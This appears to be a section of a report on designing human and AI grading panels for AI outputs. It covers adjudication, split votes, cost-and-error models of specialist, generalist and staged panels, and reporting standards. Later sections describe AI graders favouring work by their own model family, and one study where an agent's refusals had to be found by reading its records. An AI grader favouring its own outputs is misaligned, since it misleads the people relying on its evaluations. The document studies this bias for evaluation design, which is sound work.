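Seeing other people's numbers helped forecasters, but being in a team helped them more. Sharing reasons and evidence probably explains part of the difference, though team members were also taught to give constructive criticism and could motivate one another. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* reports that more cooperative teams were more accurate, as were teams that reasoned more explicitly in probabilities. Nobody assigned teams to be cooperative, so success may have led to cooperation rather than the other way round.

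In a later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) dispute the main result. People in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when, so they could get better scores by choosing easy questions or by waiting until the outcome was nearly clear. The researchers used a statistical model to separate these choices from forecasting ability. In their best-fitting models, the benefits of teams and training shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

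In the original study, Mellers and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing scores within each question, and they found that the benefits remained after accounting for when people first forecast and how often they updated. In a reply, *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers argues that choosing questions and timing is part of what makes a good forecaster. She proposes a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

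The critics' estimate is more relevant to grading panels, whoever is right about forecasting. An organizer assigns the items and sets the deadline, so graders can't benefit from learning to choose easy items or to wait. Panels need discussion and training to make people better at judging a given item at a given time, and the reanalysis casts doubt on that effect.

The content of forecasting training may not transfer to grading either. Knowing how often governments fall helps a forecaster predict the next collapse, but knowing how often memos contain errors doesn't help a grader find an error in a particular memo. Training for graders would have to cover the rubric, borderline cases and the places where graders tend to miss errors.

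Discussion can also make graders' errors more alike. If a confident grader speaks first and the others follow, the organizer loses the independence that makes averaging useful. A simple precaution is to have everyone submit a grade and a list of suspected faults before talking. The organizer can then circulate the faults without the grades and ask people to look again. Satopää and colleagues similarly suggest giving forecasters the same information before averaging their predictions. The remaining differences are then more likely to be noise, which averaging removes.

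### Settling disagreements by examining the reasons

Medical researchers need expert labels to test AI systems that read scans. Some use adjudication, in which experts settle disagreements by examining the evidence and reasons instead of counting votes. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* compares adjudication with majority voting on chest X-rays. Majority votes were more consistent than individual radiologists, but two panels still often reached different majority verdicts on several major findings. Adjudication resolved many disagreements within two rounds of discussion and increased agreement between the two panels on most findings.

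The radiologists disagreed in three main ways. Sometimes one reader had noticed something the others had missed, such as a subtle fracture. Sometimes they differed over whether a finding was pronounced enough to count, and sometimes over what to call it. A second look can settle the first kind of disagreement. The other two may need a clearer rule, since the experts may already see the same thing.

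The panels may not have become more accurate, since a senior doctor can talk a junior one out of a correct observation. It helps if the adjudicator has to point to something in the item that others can check.

The adjudicator also needs enough information to judge the case. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a test of AI models on gum disease, two specialists worked from complete charts and X-rays. They disagreed on 12 of about 105 cases and settled five of those by discussion. A third specialist, the most experienced of the three, decided the other seven but saw only written summaries, for data-protection reasons.

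Researchers vary widely in how many graders they use and how they combine the grades. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets that researchers had used to test AI systems on eye images. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more; the number was not available for the rest. Some researchers settled disagreements by discussion, some by majority vote, and others by asking a senior clinician.

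Adjudicating only the disagreements leaves shared errors uncorrected. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of screening for diabetic eye disease, the researchers accepted a severity grade as correct if the AI system and the human grader agreed on it and the image had not gone to adjudication. If both made the same mistake on such an image, that mistake was counted as correct.

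### When to report a split

A majority vote discards the size of the majority, which can matter a great deal. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time, err independently, and see as many sound items as faulty ones. When they are unanimous, they are right with probability

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.98

When three graders split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single grader, because one of the two majority votes cancels the dissenting vote. Reporting both split and unanimous votes as "the panel's verdict" hides a tenfold difference in the chance of error.

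Real splits may be even less informative, because they tend to occur on hard cases. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists decided whether patients' eye images showed disease serious enough for a referral. They agreed on 309 patients and split two to one on 26. An automated system matched the majority on 12 of those and the dissenter on 14. The system can be wrong too, and the sample is small, but this is about what one would expect if the majority's view on these patients were no more accurate than a coin toss.

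An average can also hide disagreement among graders. Ten marks of 5 have the same mean as five marks of 1 and five of 9. Ten 5s suggest that the graders agree the work is mediocre, while a split may mean that they want different things from it or that half of them found a serious fault. A reader who sees only the mean can't tell these cases apart.

Organizers should publish the spread of grades when graders disagree about taste, and the competing standards when they disagree about how good is good enough. They should send factual disagreements to an adjudicator first. If the adjudicator can't settle one, a verdict of "unresolved" with the objection attached is more useful to a reader than a score of 0.7.

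## Choosing between a few specialists, many generalists and a mixed panel

Suppose an organizer has ten AI outputs to check for serious faults and $1,200 to spend on each. A specialist charges $400 per reading and a generalist charges $100, so each output can have three specialists or twelve generalists. These prices and all the error rates below are assumptions, and different figures could change the answer.

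### Three specialists or twelve generalists

Assume that each specialist catches 70% of faulty outputs and that graders err independently. A majority of three then catches

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.78

A majority of twelve generalists is seven. If each generalist catches a share *p* of faulty outputs, the chance that exactly *k* of them flag one is

*C*(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ

where *C*(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* graders from twelve. Adding this up from seven to twelve gives the panel's catch rate. It is 4% if each generalist catches 30%, 67% if each catches 60%, and 88% if each catches 70%. The ranking reverses at about 65%, so generalists seem to need nearly the same skill as specialists before their numbers help.

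That comparison leaves out false alarms. If a specialist wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs and a generalist 10%, a rule that requires seven flags almost never rejects sound work, so the organizer can require fewer.

| Rule | Sound outputs flagged | Faulty outputs flagged, by each grader's catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of three specialists | 0.7% | 78% (at 70%) |
| Seven of twelve generalists | under 0.01% | 4% (at 30%), 39% (at 50%), 67% (at 60%), 88% (at 70%) |
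| Five of twelve generalists | 0.4% | 28% (at 30%), 81% (at 50%), 94% (at 60%), 99% (at 70%) |
| Four of twelve generalists | 2.6% | 51% (at 30%), 93% (at 50%), 98% (at 60%), over 99% (at 70%) |

If five flags are enough, the same generalists still raise fewer false alarms than the specialists, and they overtake them once each generalist catches about 49% of faulty outputs, instead of 65%. Weak generalists do worse than the specialists under any of these rules. If each catches 30% of faulty outputs, the panel catches only about half of them even when four flags are enough, and it rejects more sound work than the specialists do.

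The organizer therefore needs to know roughly how good the generalists are. Testing all twelve on 30 planted items would cost $36,000, three times the budget for grading the ten outputs, so it makes sense only if the panel will grade many more outputs.

### When graders miss the same faults

We now assume that 20% of faults are invisible to every specialist and 20%, not necessarily the same ones, to every generalist. We also assume that graders catch more of the remaining faults, so that each grader's average catch rate is unchanged. For example, a generalist who catches 60% of all faults catches 75% of the faults visible to generalists.

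| Panel | Independent errors | 20% of faults invisible to the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three specialists at 70%, two flags needed | 78% | 77% |
| Twelve generalists at 30%, five flags needed | 28% | 39% |
| Twelve generalists at 50%, five flags needed | 81% | 77% |
| Twelve generalists at 60%, five flags needed | 94% | 80% |
| Twelve generalists at 70%, five flags needed | 99% | 80% |

The ranking still reverses at about 50%, but the better panel's advantage is much smaller. The lead of twelve generalists who are individually as good as the specialists shrinks from 21 percentage points to about three. The weakest generalists improve, because the faults they catch are now concentrated on fewer outputs, which makes it easier for an output to reach five flags.

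An average catch rate doesn't show whether generalists all miss the same faults, so an organizer testing them should also look for faults that none of them found.

### A staged panel

Instead of counting flags, the organizer can ask readers to report specific faults and have a specialist check each report. Here are three ways to spend the same $1,200:

- eight generalists read the output, and a specialist checks their reports
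- four generalists and a specialist read it, and a second specialist checks the reports
- two specialists read it, and a third checks the reports.

Assume that the generalists are weak, with a catch rate of 30%, and that the checker confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly upholds 5% of mistaken reports. For the first panel, with independent errors, the catch rate is

0.9 × (1 − 0.7⁸) = 0.85

The table also shows what happens if 20% of faults are invisible to all the generalists, or to all the specialists until someone points them out.

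| First readers | Independent errors | Generalists share a blind spot | Specialists share a blind spot | Sound outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight generalists | 85% | 70% | 85% | 3.9% |
| Four generalists, one specialist | 84% | 81% | 84% | 2.2% |
| Two specialists | 82% | 82% | 71% | 0.5% |

Generalists who were nearly useless in a majority vote now contribute a lot, because one good report is enough. But much of the gain comes from checking. Two specialists and a checker catch 82% of faults, compared with 78% for the same three people voting, and they reject sound work slightly less often.

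The argument for mixing the two groups is that it protects an organizer who doesn't know which group has the blind spot. In this table, the mixed panel is never the best at catching faults, but it is the only one above 80% in every column. An organizer who cares most about not rejecting sound work might still choose the specialists.

All three panels miss any fault that no reader reports. They also lose the 10% of reported faults that the checker wrongly dismisses, so none can catch more than 90% of faults. A second check of dismissed reports would help catch those faults. Somebody has to read a sample of the unflagged outputs in full to find faults that no reader reported.

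For example, Dubois and colleagues searched an AI agent's records for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find cases in which it had refused to do a task. The search found a few, but reading the records by hand turned up clear refusals that were worded differently. They recommend using automated tools to flag cases for people to review.

Specialists who check reported errors can also get too many reports. Farrow and colleagues tried an AI fact-checker on 380 medical answers with planted errors that had not changed the answers' rubric scores. It flagged about 78% of the errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the unaltered versions. Nobody checked those claims, so some may have been wrong, but a specialist would still have had to look at more than half of the unaltered answers.

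After confirming that a statement is wrong, the checker still has to judge whether the error matters. In the same study, pairs of clinical reviewers agreed in only 69.2% of cases on whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The checker needs a rule for how serious a fault has to be to count.

### The same choice for three kinds of item

If an item has a short answer and a key, the organizer should spend the specialist's time on the key. One investment-banking task from Bencheck and colleagues asks for investors' net annual return. The key is 29.79%, and anything from 29.49% to 30.09% is acceptable. It takes a banker to work out that figure, but one or two generalists, or an AI grader, can compare answers with it and refer to the specialist any that differ but come with a sensible explanation.

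Grading a specialist proof requires people who know the field. *QEDBench*, a test of AI graders on university-level mathematics, recruited 48 evaluators and gave them only problems from areas in which they had published. Two people graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The organizer in the example could do much the same with three specialists, having two read the proof and the third examine any gap they report. A generalist could still be worth $100 for checking that the cited theorems exist and establish what the proof needs. For a research-level proof, the organizer may not be able to find three specialists at any price.

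For a professional document judged partly on taste, such as a slide deck for a client, one panel probably shouldn't grade everything. When Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI models on professional tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A single grade for each document doesn't show how graders weighed appearance against accuracy, and a different mix of graders could have changed which model won.

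The organizer could have one specialist read the document for errors and a second check the reported errors, then spend the remaining $400 on four people like the intended readers. Four readers are too few to measure taste on one document, but across ten documents they would give a rough idea of which system readers prefer. The error findings and reader preferences should be kept separate. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, adds that a grading method must apply a stated standard and justify the result, as well as agree with human graders. This requirement applies to other professions too.

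### AI graders as cheap panel members

An AI model can read an output for a tiny fraction of what a person costs, and prices are still falling. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) grade proofs as pass or fail about as well as leading models, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

AI graders are already close to human ones by the usual measure, which is agreement with human graders. *GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with one another. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* reports a correlation of 0.54 between an AI grader's scores and human partial-credit scores on business cases, which is also close to the agreement between human graders.

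But AI graders may do worse on AI-written work, which is what these panels grade. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tested whether an AI grader could replace a human reviewer, using an expert's grades as the reference. GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by AI models. The correlation between AI and human grades for whether an answer reached the correct result was 0.76 for human-written answers and 0.62 for AI-written ones. This may be because AI-written answers contain more errors that look right to another AI model, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

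The best AI grader in *QEDBench*, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. These models are no longer current, and newer ones have found nearly all the errors in some tests. But even GPT-5.2 Pro's 62% catch rate is twice that of the generalists in the staged example. Adding a grader with that rate to the mixed panel would raise the panel's catch rate from 84% to about 88% if the grader's errors were independent of everyone else's. The checker would then account for most of the bad proofs still missed.

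Adding hundreds more AI readers would achieve little, because they share so many errors. At the correlation that Kohli measured, any number of them would be worth at most 2.6 independent readings. The first five graders in Kohli's panel of nine provided 90% of its independent information. Using a different kind of AI grader doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper, faster models tended to be wrong in the same places as large language models.

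Small models may be more useful in a staged panel than in a vote. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.4 between the errors of leading models, even those from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Small models' extra mistakes count against them in a majority vote, but as first readers they can be useful by reporting something the others missed, as long as the checker can handle their false alarms.

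### Whether AI graders favor their relatives

An AI grader may also prefer work by its own model or by other models from the same company. This preference is hard to measure because a good model's answers deserve high marks from every grader, including itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how different graders judge the same model's answers. When Qwen's answers were compared with those of other models, the Qwen grader gave them 62% of the available support and the other graders gave them 54%. All four model families in the study showed this preference, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

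The graders' choices also depended heavily on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the order, the graders picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons. The graders were fairly old open models, so current ones may be more consistent, but showing every pair in both orders is an easy precaution.

Detailed marking criteria do not remove AI graders' preference for their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked AI models to judge whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then checked the judgments against the results of running the programs. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, right 97% of the time. But when programs failed a test, it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as those written by an unrelated model. Allowing for how hard the programs were to judge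 reduced the ratio but mostly left it between 7 and 15. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100. In another experiment, combining graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Not every study finds a problem. In *QEDBench*, the effect of sharing a model family was negligible, between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements, which contained no prose that could reveal the author's style. The models did not favor their own sets when the author was hidden. When the researchers added labels, the models raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's, whether or not the labels were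 true.

Hiding authors' names is worthwhile, but it doesn't hide a familiar writing style. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, text from a grader's own model family was more predictable to that grader, and this accounted statistically for much of the grader's preference for it.

The safest choice is an AI grader unrelated to any system being tested. Bencheck and colleagues instead replaced a panel of AI graders with one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used it to score ten models, three of them Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro came second, 0.8 points ahead of the next model. There is no evidence that favoritism produced that lead, but a bias much smaller than GPT-5's 4-point bias could have produced it.

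The organizer could also remove each grader's verdicts on systems related to that grader, but then different panels would grade different systems, and a system could gain from losing a harsh grader. The organizer would have to correct for differences in severity using the graders' marks on shared items.

### What a panel should publish about its graders

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of chemical and biological knowledge after consulting 23 experts, but its requirements for graders would suit almost any panel.

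| Subject | Human graders | AI graders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who graded | Qualifications, affiliations, number, recruitment and any training | The underlying model and any changes to it |
| How they graded | Instructions, whether graders knew who wrote the work, graders per item, and how disagreements were settled | Instructions, an example prompt, and how repeated gradings were combined |
| How consistent they were | A measure of agreement | Whether anyone compared the grades with those of people or another AI grader, and the result |

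The standard sets a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. For example, stating that agreement was high meets the minimum, but full credit requires a suitable statistic. If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body that can vouch for them.

Their model answer for a fictional test includes details that reports often leave out. Three graders scored each response, spending an average of eight minutes per question. They disagreed on 23% of the questions, discussed each disagreement for 15 minutes, and excluded the 7% of responses on which they still could not agree. Readers need the exclusion rate because removing the hardest cases can make both the graders and the AI system look better than they are.

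STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a panel could get full credit and still miss most faults. A panel that looks for errors should also publish its catch rate and false-alarm rate, how many known items each rate is based on, and how it chose those items. "Caught 14 of 20 planted faults" is more informative than "70% accurate" because it shows how little evidence there is.

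A staged panel should also state how many reports the checker dismissed and what someone found by reading unflagged outputs in full. If the panel includes AI graders, it should list any tested systems related to them and give the results with and without those graders.
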